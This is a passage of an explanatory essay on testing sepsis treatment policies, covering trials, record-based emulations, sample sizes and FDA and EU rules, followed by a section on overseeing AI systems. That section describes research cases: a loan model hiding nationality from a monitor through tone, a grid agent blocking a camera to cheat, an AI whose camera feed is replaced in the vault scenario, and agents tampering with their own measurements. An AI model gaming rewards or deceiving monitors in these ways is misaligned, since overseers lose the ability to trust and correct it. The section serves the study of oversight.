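Confounding that exaggerated the benefit in the records would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove confounding, because a trial that is too small can also give a non-significant result. *ABC'S of AI* cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The 2025 Australian emulation also estimated 0.95, and the OVISS odds ratio corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.90. Both fall within that interval, so the trials were compatible with both. The trials also mostly compared vasopressin with no vasopressin, while the disputed question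 is when to start it.

Intermountain Health's VASSPR trial, mentioned earlier, compares two written rules for when to start vasopressin. It runs at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, doctors following the lower-threshold rule should start vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Doctors following the other rule wait for a higher dose. ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, which reproduces the official registry entry, lists 2,050 participants and a start date of January 2024.

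VASSPR's results appear to have been published in October 2026. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) describes a randomised study in JAMA in which earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that the study included 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals, and Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) attributes it to researchers at Intermountain Health. The team, the number of hospitals and the comparison all match VASSPR, so this is almost certainly the same trial, although the number of patients is nearly twice the registered figure.

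With about 1,980 patients in each group and mortality near 40 per cent, the margin of error on the difference in mortality would be about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The OVISS odds ratio implies a fall in mortality of about 5 points. The trial would probably have detected an effect that large from starting vasopressin earlier, if doctors had mostly followed the rules. It could have missed a benefit of 1 or 2 points.

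This is strong evidence against the idea that earlier treatment is much better for patients in general. It is weaker evidence against the OVISS rule, which sets the treatment time for each patient from many measurements, because no trial has compared that rule with current care.

### A vitamin C protocol

In 2017, the intensive care doctor Paul Marik and colleagues described a simple treatment for severe sepsis that combined vitamin C, thiamine (vitamin B1) and the steroid hydrocortisone. Of 47 patients who received it over seven months, 4 (8.5 per cent) died in hospital, compared with 19 of 47 similar patients (40.4 per cent) in the seven months before.

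The relative risk is 4.75 in favour of treatment, which gives an E-value of about 9. By that measure, this result is far more robust to hidden confounding than the OVISS result, whose E-value is 1.46.

Later trials did not find the benefit. In VITAMINS (2020), 216 patients with septic shock received either the full combination of vitamins and hydrocortisone or hydrocortisone alone. Over the first week, the median time alive without vasopressors was 122.1 hours with the combination and 124.6 hours with hydrocortisone alone. Since both groups received the steroid, the trial could not show whether the steroid helped. VICTAS (2021) compared the full combination with a placebo in 501 patients. Mortality at 30 days was 22 per cent with the combination and 24 per cent with the placebo, although the trial stopped early when its funding ended.

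LOVIT (2022) tested vitamin C alone against a placebo in 872 patients. By day 28, 44.5 per cent of those given vitamin C had died or still needed organ support, compared with 38.5 per cent of the placebo group (relative risk 1.21, confidence interval 1.04 to 1.40). Vitamin C, the main ingredient of a protocol that had seemed to prevent most deaths, may therefore be harmful.

It is unclear why the 2017 result was so wrong. Patients and staff may have differed between the two periods, and other care may have changed when the hospital introduced the protocol. Such differences can combine, so even a very high E-value doesn't guarantee that the comparison was fair.

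### When records and trials agree

Vitamin C is an extreme case, and better studies of records have often agreed with trials. The best-known test is RCT-DUPLICATE, which used American insurance claims to copy the designs of 32 drug trials. Wang and Schneeweiss published the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team registered each protocol before looking at outcomes, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics recorded before treatment.

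The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose designs the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the others. The table gives some of the hazard ratios, which compare how quickly the outcome occurred in the two groups. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment under study.

| Trial | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted | Randomised trial |
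|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| TRITON-TIMI (heart disease) | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

For LEADER and EMPA-REG, adjusting for measured characteristics turned a badly exaggerated benefit into one close to the trial's result. This is good evidence that such adjustment can sometimes remove most of the confounding. The CAROLINA result is also impressive because the team registered and ran its analysis before the trial's results were public, so it could not have tuned the method to match them.

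In IMPACT, however, the treatment looked harmful in the records but beneficial in the trial. Wang and Schneeweiss link some of the disagreements between records and lung trials to patients having to stop their usual medicines when they entered the trial, which rarely happens in ordinary care. In such cases, the records and the trial measured slightly different effects, so confounding may not be the main reason they disagree.

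The agreement is also less precise than one might expect from a correlation of 0.93. Across all the pairs, the hazard ratio from one source would be expected to be between about 0.68 and 1.48 times that from the other in 95 per cent of cases. Errors of that size matter little if a drug halves the risk of death, but they could easily hide or create an effect like the one OVISS reported. The team also chose trials that looked feasible to copy, and decided which emulations counted as close after seeing the results.

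A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement across 106 pairs of emulations and trials. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close emulations. On average, the emulations did not exaggerate or understate effects by much, but only 59 per cent of their estimates were within 20 per cent of the trial's.

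All of the emulations in the review came after the trials they copied, so researchers could have known the answer in advance. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 comparisons in which the observational studies came before the trials. Those observational studies exaggerated the reduction in deaths by about 31 per cent on a ratio scale. Researchers evaluating a new treatment policy also have no trial result to check against.

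### Does intensive care resemble the cases that agreed?

Only two of the 106 pairs came from intensive care, so there is little direct evidence on whether emulations work there. The features that predicted agreement also give little reason to expect that they do.

In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* (2023), Heyard, Held and colleagues examined 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. Three features explained most of the disagreement: treatment started in hospital, stopping some existing medicines on entry to the trial, and effects that were slow to appear. Duke University's *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) still lists treatment started in hospital among the main challenges.

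Part of that problem is specific to insurance claims, which do not record drugs given in hospital. The emulation of TRITON-TIMI had to begin when patients collected their first prescription after discharge, so it left out everyone who had died in hospital. An intensive care database includes patients who die in hospital, along with hourly doses and laboratory results, so on this point it is better than the data behind RCT-DUPLICATE.

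Eleven of the 32 trials set out a loading dose or a schedule for changing the dose. Few patients in the records had followed these schedules, so Wang and Schneeweiss compared people who started each drug and assumed that their doctors then chose doses well. A sepsis policy consists almost entirely of rules for changing doses, which the project could not copy.

Many of the successful emulations compared two drugs that a doctor might prescribe to similar patients with a long-term condition, whereas in intensive care doctors often raise a dose because of a sudden decline that itself predicts death. RCT-DUPLICATE accepted a trial only if the records contained the key confounders, and a vasopressin trial probably would not have met that requirement.

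One exception is a Swedish emulation, described by Wang and colleagues, of IDEAL, a trial of whether to start dialysis early or late in patients with failing kidneys. Like the vasopressin question, this one is about timing, but the emulation agreed with the trial. More traditional analyses of the same registry had reversed the result because they mishandled the time that patients had to survive before starting dialysis. A careful design can therefore remove some large errors even in a study of timing. But kidney function usually declines over months and doctors measure it regularly, so a hidden change in the patient's condition is less likely to drive the decision.

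Agreement elsewhere is a good reason to take well-designed studies of records seriously. For intensive care dosing, it doesn't yet justify skipping the trial.

### How to put a readable policy on trial

Researchers testing a decision tree in a trial must decide whom or what to randomise. If they randomise each patient separately, the same doctor may treat one patient by the tree and the next by judgement. A doctor who has learned a short rule can't easily forget it, so the second patient may get much the same care as the first, which would hide the policy's effect.

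Randomising whole hospitals avoids this, but patients in one hospital share staff, equipment and local habits, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a hospital. With 100 patients per hospital and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

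VASSPR reduces this drawback by using what a University of Aberdeen summary calls a cluster-crossover design. Each hospital uses one threshold for a period and then switches to the other, so researchers can compare each hospital with itself. With only 13 hospitals, a trial without the switch could easily have the better ones in the same group by chance.

FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot for about 300 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, in which the electronic health record randomises each patient to early or standard vasopressin and prompts the doctor according to the norepinephrine dose. The pilot mainly tests whether these prompts lead doctors to start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses in the two groups.

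A trial can validate a policy in the sense used here only if one group receives current care. CLOVERS compared two protocols, so, as Shapiro and colleagues point out, it cannot show whether either one is better than letting doctors decide. VASSPR has the same limitation because it compared two thresholds.

A readable rule is easier to test in a randomised trial. The lower-threshold rule in VASSPR fits in one sentence, so researchers can put it in a protocol, an ethics committee can examine it, and nurses can notice when someone departs from it. Doctors can also object in advance to a branch that looks dangerous. Researchers can test a neural network too if software runs it at the bedside, but the hospital must then supply accurate data every few hours, and doctors may be less willing to follow advice they can't check.

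### How many patients it takes

Suppose that 15 per cent of patients die under current care, as the planners of CLOVERS assumed for patients given more fluid, and that a decision tree would lower this to 13 per cent. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two mortality rates. The figure of 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and 1.28 gives the trial a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here,

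n = 10.5 × (0.1275 + 0.1131) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,300,

so the trial needs about 12,600 patients in total. The same formula gives about 2,300 for the fall of 4.5 points that CLOVERS was designed to detect, close to the 2,320 its researchers planned for. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

A trial in septic shock, where mortality is higher, would need even more patients. It would take about 23,500 to detect a fall in mortality from 35 to 33 per cent.

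CLOVERS took almost four years to enrol 1,563 patients at 60 centres. At that rate, a trial of 12,600 patients would take more than 30 years. Trials like VASSPR can enrol patients faster because they recommend a rule to whole hospitals and treat patients during ordinary care. If the October 2026 result is from VASSPR, 13 hospitals enrolled 3,959 patients in about two and a half years. A few hundred hospitals could therefore test a short policy for a two-point reduction in mortality within a few years, even after allowing for the similarity of patients within hospitals. Such a trial would be expensive, but because sepsis is so common, two fewer deaths per 100 patients would save many lives.

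### When doctors do not follow the rule

The calculation assumes that everyone follows the policy. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied a hospital where the written protocol was to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. The rule is simple, but doctors followed it for only 98 of 155 patients (63.2 per cent).

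If a policy helps only patients whose doctors follow it, 63 per cent adherence would reduce a two-point benefit to about 1.3 points. The trial would then need about 32,000 patients instead of 12,600.

Analysing only the patients whose doctors followed the rule would bring confounding back. In de Nadal's study, 30.6 per cent of patients died when doctors kept to the protocol and 52.6 per cent when they did not. After adjustment, departing from it was still associated with 2.27 times the odds of death (interval 1.08 to 4.85). Given the trial results, a 22-point difference is far too large to be a plausible effect of vasopressin timing. Doctors probably depart from protocols more often when a patient is doing badly, and de Nadal says confounding by indication may explain the result.

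Researchers usually compare everyone assigned to the policy with everyone assigned to current care, whatever treatment each patient received. This preserves the random assignment, but it measures the effect of telling doctors to use the policy, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. The first effect is often more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the policy, if its doctors would follow the policy about as often as those in the trial did.

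### What a successful trial leaves open

Trial results can go out of date. ARISE FLUIDS enrolled patients for four years, and a large trial of a policy might take longer. If standard care improves in the meantime, the policy may no longer be better than what doctors already do. Developers may also want to retrain the policy on newer data, but if retraining changes the tree, the original trial only partly supports the new policy.

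Trial results may also not carry over to patients outside the trial. Of 2,080 eligible patients in ARISE FLUIDS, 1,000 entered the trial. Doctors could exclude patients if they thought either strategy was unsuitable, and the trial also left out people whose heart failure limited how much fluid they could have. A trial of a decision tree with similar exclusions would provide no evidence about these patients, even if one of the tree's branches covers them.

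A trial also gives much less information about a single leaf than about the whole tree. Suppose a tree has four leaves with equal numbers of patients. Three of them lower mortality by 3 percentage points and the fourth raises it by 1, so the whole tree lowers it by 2. In a trial of 12,600 patients, the fourth leaf would contain about 3,150, and the margin of error for its effect would be about 2.5 points. The trial would probably show that the tree lowers mortality, but would be unlikely to show that the fourth leaf raises it. Detecting a rise from 15 to 16 per cent would take about 55,000 patients in that leaf alone.

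When a trial examines many subgroups, some will differ by chance. In CLOVERS, mortality among patients on long-term dialysis was 20.2 percentage points lower with less fluid, but this subgroup had only 73 patients and the confidence interval ran from −41.9 to +1.5. Someone could easily add a branch to a decision tree that gives less fluid to patients on dialysis. The branch would be readable and medically plausible, since these patients have trouble getting rid of excess fluid, but it would need its own trial.

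## Overseeing AI systems whose decisions can be read but whose effects cannot

A hospital can test a decision tree in a clinical trial, even if the trial takes years and leaves the effects of single branches uncertain. Other decisions that people may hand to AI systems, such as who gets a loan or which law a government should pass, are harder to test. The overseer of such a system may be able to read every decision it makes and still, like a doctor with a readable tree, be unable to tell whether those decisions lead to better outcomes.

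### The argument in general form

1. An overseer who can read every decision learns what the system does.
2. To judge whether the decisions are good, the overseer must also know what follows from them and what would have followed from the alternatives.
3. Reading the decisions does not provide that knowledge, and the available records may not provide it either.

If all three premises hold, an overseer can see everything a system does without being able to tell whether it does more good than harm.

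The first premise is safe for a short tree, because the branches are the whole decision process. It is less safe for a language model that writes out its reasons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality.

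With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through its tone. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers showed that the model's decisions depended on nationality by changing the nationality on the applications and running the model again. Rerunning the model can show what it would decide, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

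The second premise has exceptions. A bank that forbids the use of nationality doesn't need repayment data to object to a model that uses it, and a user who catches an AI system lying can complain even if the lie did no harm. The premise applies when a decision is meant to produce an outcome, such as a patient's survival.

### What opens the gap

Whether the third premise holds depends on the setting. Four conditions make it more likely, and a bank's loans show how each one works.

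- Outcomes are late or noisy. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a recession can make a sensible loan fail.
- Nobody sees the result of the option not taken. If the bank rejects an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid.
- Unrecorded information influenced past decisions. A loan officer may have turned someone down for giving evasive answers in an interview, so accepted and rejected applicants with identical files may differ.
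- The overseer cannot experiment. A bank could approve a few applicants at random and accept some losses, but a government cannot give half of its copies of the country a different law.

Late or noisy outcomes make an evaluation slow and expensive, but enough time and data can overcome them. The other three together can make it impossible in the same sense as with hospital records, because different underlying effects could produce the same data. If the overseer can experiment, or if the records contain everything that influenced past decisions and those decisions varied enough, a large enough sample is all the overseer needs to estimate the value of a new policy.

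| Decision | When the outcome is known | Can anyone try the alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| A move in Go | At the end of the game | Yes, by replaying from the same position |
| Which video to recommend | Within minutes | Yes, by showing random users different videos |
| A loan | After years | Sometimes, if the bank approves some applicants at random |
| A vasopressor dose | After days or weeks | Only in a trial |
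| A national law on AI | After years or decades | Hardly ever |

People can evaluate a Go program's decisions without understanding them. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the reward in Go is perfectly specified, because the rules determine who has won. A team can therefore test a baffling style of play by having the program play a thousand games and counting its wins.

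A computer-checked proof needs no outcome data. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If every step passes, the theorem is true given the axioms, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and an AI system found it by a process nobody can explain. The check is sufficient because a proof's correctness depends only on its text, which the checker has in full. A treatment policy can't be validated from its text alone, because whether it saves lives also depends on how patients' bodies respond to the treatment.

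People still have to read the theorem, because a checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses what they wanted to prove. The earlier proof about a sepsis policy has this limitation, because its theorem is about a mathematical model and not real patients.

### Inaccessible information and the guarded vault

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have studied a closely related problem. Paul Christiano calls information inaccessible if nobody can check it directly and a model trained on checkable facts would not produce it as a by-product. For example, we can check a prediction of what someone will say next, but not a claim about what they are thinking. We can check a claim about what would happen under other conditions, at least statistically, if we can create those conditions in an experiment. By this definition, a drug's average effect is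 accessible to researchers who can run a trial, but may be inaccessible to those who have only old records.

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), developed the idea in a 2021 report on what it calls eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating complicated machinery. The overseers can see the system's commands and a camera feed, but the commands are too complex for them to predict their effects. In the version in You On AI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a thief takes the diamond and replaces the feed with a recording of it on its pedestal, so the overseers think it is safe even though the AI's internal model of the vault includes the theft.

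Training the system to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, may not solve the problem, because trainers can reward only answers they are able to judge. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, a system that tells the truth and one that says whatever the questioner will believe give different answers only when the questioner is mistaken, as in the vault. Rewarding answers that the trainers can judge correctly therefore does not favor one system over the other.

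This problem has the same structure as the two worlds with identical hospital records, and more training data of the same kind would not help here either. ARC held a prize competition for solutions in early 2022. ARC reports that it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, but it kept working on the problem afterwards.

The AI in the vault has information that its overseers lack, so a method for getting honest answers would tell them that the diamond is gone. That method would not help with the hospital policy, because training on World B's records gave it no hidden knowledge that the drug saves lives. An honest estimate from those records would put mortality without the drug at 30 per cent, when the true figure is 45. Eliciting latent knowledge would therefore protect people from a system that conceals what it has learned, but could not correct what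 a system learned from confounded data.

### Supervising the process or the outcome

Overseers who cannot see a decision's effects may prefer to judge how the system reached it. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning, distinguishes two ways to train a system. Outcome supervision rewards results, while process supervision rewards steps that people judge to be sound.

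Ought recommends process supervision for two reasons. It can be used for long-term questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, where Ought says gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It also gives the system less to gain from manipulating the measure of success. Ought points out that people already trust some plans on reasoning alone. Engineers correctly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had flown one before, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

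Intensive care is a harder case for this approach because doctors have no theory of septic shock that predicts whether adding vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine will save lives. The telescope's engineers had reliable theories of how the parts would behave, and could test many of those parts on the ground. Ought's medical example is a procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements, which includes checking whether each study is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials. A good process for a medical question therefore depends on someone having measured outcomes.

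Process supervision has worked well where people can recognise a correct step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that rewarding each correct step led to better performance on mathematics problems than rewarding correct final answers, even when the researchers judged the models by their final answers. But while a mathematician can see that a line of algebra is right, an intensive care specialist can usually say only that a dose is reasonable.

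Farquhar and colleagues developed a form of process supervision for AI systems whose plans may become too sophisticated for people to follow. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all later steps, so a system can learn to prepare a trick now that pays off later. Their method, MONA, trains the system to choose the action a in state s that maximises

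r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The system gains nothing from a long plan unless the overseer can see the point of each step.

In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on the researchers' tests. Training with MONA led to lower scores on the model's tests than ordinary training did, but higher scores on the researchers' tests.

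The approval must not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the loan system learned to influence that model through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. MONA therefore excludes outcome feedback. The drawback is that a system trained this way would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

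*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the overseer is itself an imperfect model. A program on a small grid should push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two. In the original study, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath's best version with learned approval also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time and mostly failed at the task. Much of that failure may be due to short training, since Heath used 1,536 steps and the original study used about a million.

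A system trained on specialists' approval of treatment policies would learn to recommend what they find convincing. That protects patients from strange and dangerous plans. But specialists cannot tell which of two plausible rules works better by reading them, and training a system on their opinions does not solve this. If specialists wrongly believe that a drug helps, the system will learn to recommend it.

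### What regulators ask

Since 2016, US law has excluded software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that it must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration issued its current interpretation in January 2026 as final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

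Most of the FDA's recommendations under this criterion concern the software's decisions. Developers should explain in plain language which data the software needs, how it works and how it applied its logic to the patient. They should also describe the results of any clinical studies that validated the software's recommendations. A doctor can then see what evidence of benefit exists, but the criterion does not specify a minimum amount.

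One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules, so a hospital could use it without the agency checking whether it improves outcomes.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that urgency makes people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not explained which decisions are time-critical. Software that tells doctors when to start a vasopressor in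 septic shock almost certainly counts, and would remain a medical device no matter how short its decision tree was.

The FDA's reason is weaker for a tree with three leaves, since a doctor could study it months before the emergency. Regulating such software as a device is still sensible, because a doctor could not tell whether the tree helps patients just by reading it, however long they had. But device status does not guarantee a randomised trial. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

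The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for a system's decisions and for its performance after release. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists what providers of high-risk systems must do before release, including managing risks, recording logs, arranging human oversight and supplying instructions. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and the instructions must state how accurate it was in tests. A provider could meet that requirement with a model that predicts deaths accurately, even if acting on its predictions would harm patients, as with the asthma rule.

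According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72*, providers must set up a monitoring system that actively collects and reviews data on how the AI performs in real use, and must respond to what they find. Another article requires them to report serious incidents.

Monitoring can reveal effects that inspection and old records cannot. If a hospital in World B adopted the rule to withhold the drug, mortality among these patients would rise from 35 to 45 per cent, and a provider that counted deaths would see the increase. But comparing deaths before and after a change can mislead, as it did with the vitamin C protocol, and a rise of one or two percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The Act does not require a comparison group that continues with current care.

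Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for AI in regulated products are delayed by one year, to 2 August 2028. This second group includes medical devices, for which separate European law already requires clinical evidence.

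It is unclear how much monitoring the amended Act requires of a medical device released in 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* states that the duties to monitor and to report incidents have applied to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the Act generally exempts high-risk systems released before its main rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for providers.

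### Whether readability matters if outcomes are what count

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not put explanation ahead of tested performance. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it was effective. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. London thinks insisting on a readable system can harm patients if careful tests show that an opaque one is more accurate.

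The evidence on sepsis supports much of this. Specialists could give good reasons for more fluid or less, and for earlier or later vasopressin, but the trials found no clear difference in survival. A hospital should prefer an opaque policy that lowered mortality in a large trial to a readable one that nobody has tested. But London's standard can guide that choice only after someone has done the trial, and a team that reports only how accurately its system predicts outcomes has not met it.

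Defenders of readable systems can reply that readability is useful even when the policy's effects are unknown. A family can contest a decision if they can show that the software used the wrong blood pressure. An investigator can establish whether a patient died after doctors followed the rule or after they departed from it. Engineers can repair a single branch without retraining the whole system, as Caruana and colleagues did when they deleted the asthma effect.

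These are good reasons to prefer the readable policy if two policies have performed equally well in trials, or if neither has been tested in one. They are also why a court or hospital board might insist on readable rules. But all three reasons depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. A family is unlikely to contest a correctly applied rule that raises the risk of death from 30 to 32 per cent, because no single death would look like a mistake.

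### Evaluating a system from its own logs

An AI system that makes decisions alone can leave much better records than a doctor. Suppose software uses only the chart to decide which patients in the leaf from World B receive the drug, and logs its inputs and the probability with which it chose each treatment. The software cannot respond to the uncharted sign, so its decisions have no hidden confounding, and the log contains the probabilities the analyst needs for importance sampling.

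If the software gives the drug 5 per cent of the time, about 50 of 1,000 patients receive it, and about 14 of them die. Mortality estimated from the log would be about 29 per cent with the drug and 45 per cent without it, which are the true figures. With only 50 treated patients, the first estimate has a margin of error of about 12.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the very large effect in World B, but the software would need to treat many thousands of patients to detect a difference of two points.

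Choosing treatments partly at random is an experiment on patients, so it needs the same ethical review as a trial. A hospital might allow it between two doses that doctors consider equally good. It would not allow the software to withhold a treatment at random from patients who clearly need it, so those patients would still have no comparison group.

A decision tree normally makes no random choices, so every patient in a leaf gets the same treatment, and even a long log of its decisions has no overlap within a leaf. The thresholds between leaves do allow a limited comparison. If a tree adds vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25, analysts can compare patients just below that dose with patients just above it, who should be nearly alike. This can show whether vasopressin helps patients close to the threshold, provided that nothing else changes there. It cannot show whether starting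 vasopressin at 0.15 would have been better.

Human overrides bring hidden confounding back. Suppose the software randomly recommends giving or withholding the drug, with equal probability, for each of 1,000 patients in World B. Doctors always accept a recommendation to give the drug. When the software recommends withholding it, they give the drug anyway to 80 per cent of patients with the uncharted sign and to none of the others.

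| | Mortality with the drug | Mortality without it |
|---|---|---|
| If doctors never overruled the software | 28.8% | 45.0% |
| Grouped by the treatment patients received | 34.1% | 28.3% |
| Grouped by the software's recommendation | 28.8% | 36.0% |

An analyst who groups patients by the treatment they received would conclude that the drug kills people, because the doctors moved 200 very sick patients into the treated group. Grouping patients by the treatment recommended, like comparing the assigned groups in a trial, correctly shows that the drug helps, but the effect measured here is less than half the drug's actual effect.

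The doctors in this example saved lives by overruling the software, so a hospital should not forbid overruling. But the AI Act's requirement of human oversight will often make a system's effects harder to measure. A log of only the final treatment would be nearly as hard to interpret as an ordinary hospital database. The log should also contain the software's recommendation, its probability and the doctor's reason for any change.

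Checking a policy's effects requires a trustworthy record of outcomes, even when the log of decisions is complete. Hospitals can count deaths reliably, and a treatment policy cannot alter the count. An AI agent with access to the sensors or tests that measure its success may be able to alter the results, like the program that blocked the camera. Randomising such an agent's actions would then show which actions lead to good measurements, and in the vault, replacing the camera feed would rank among the best.
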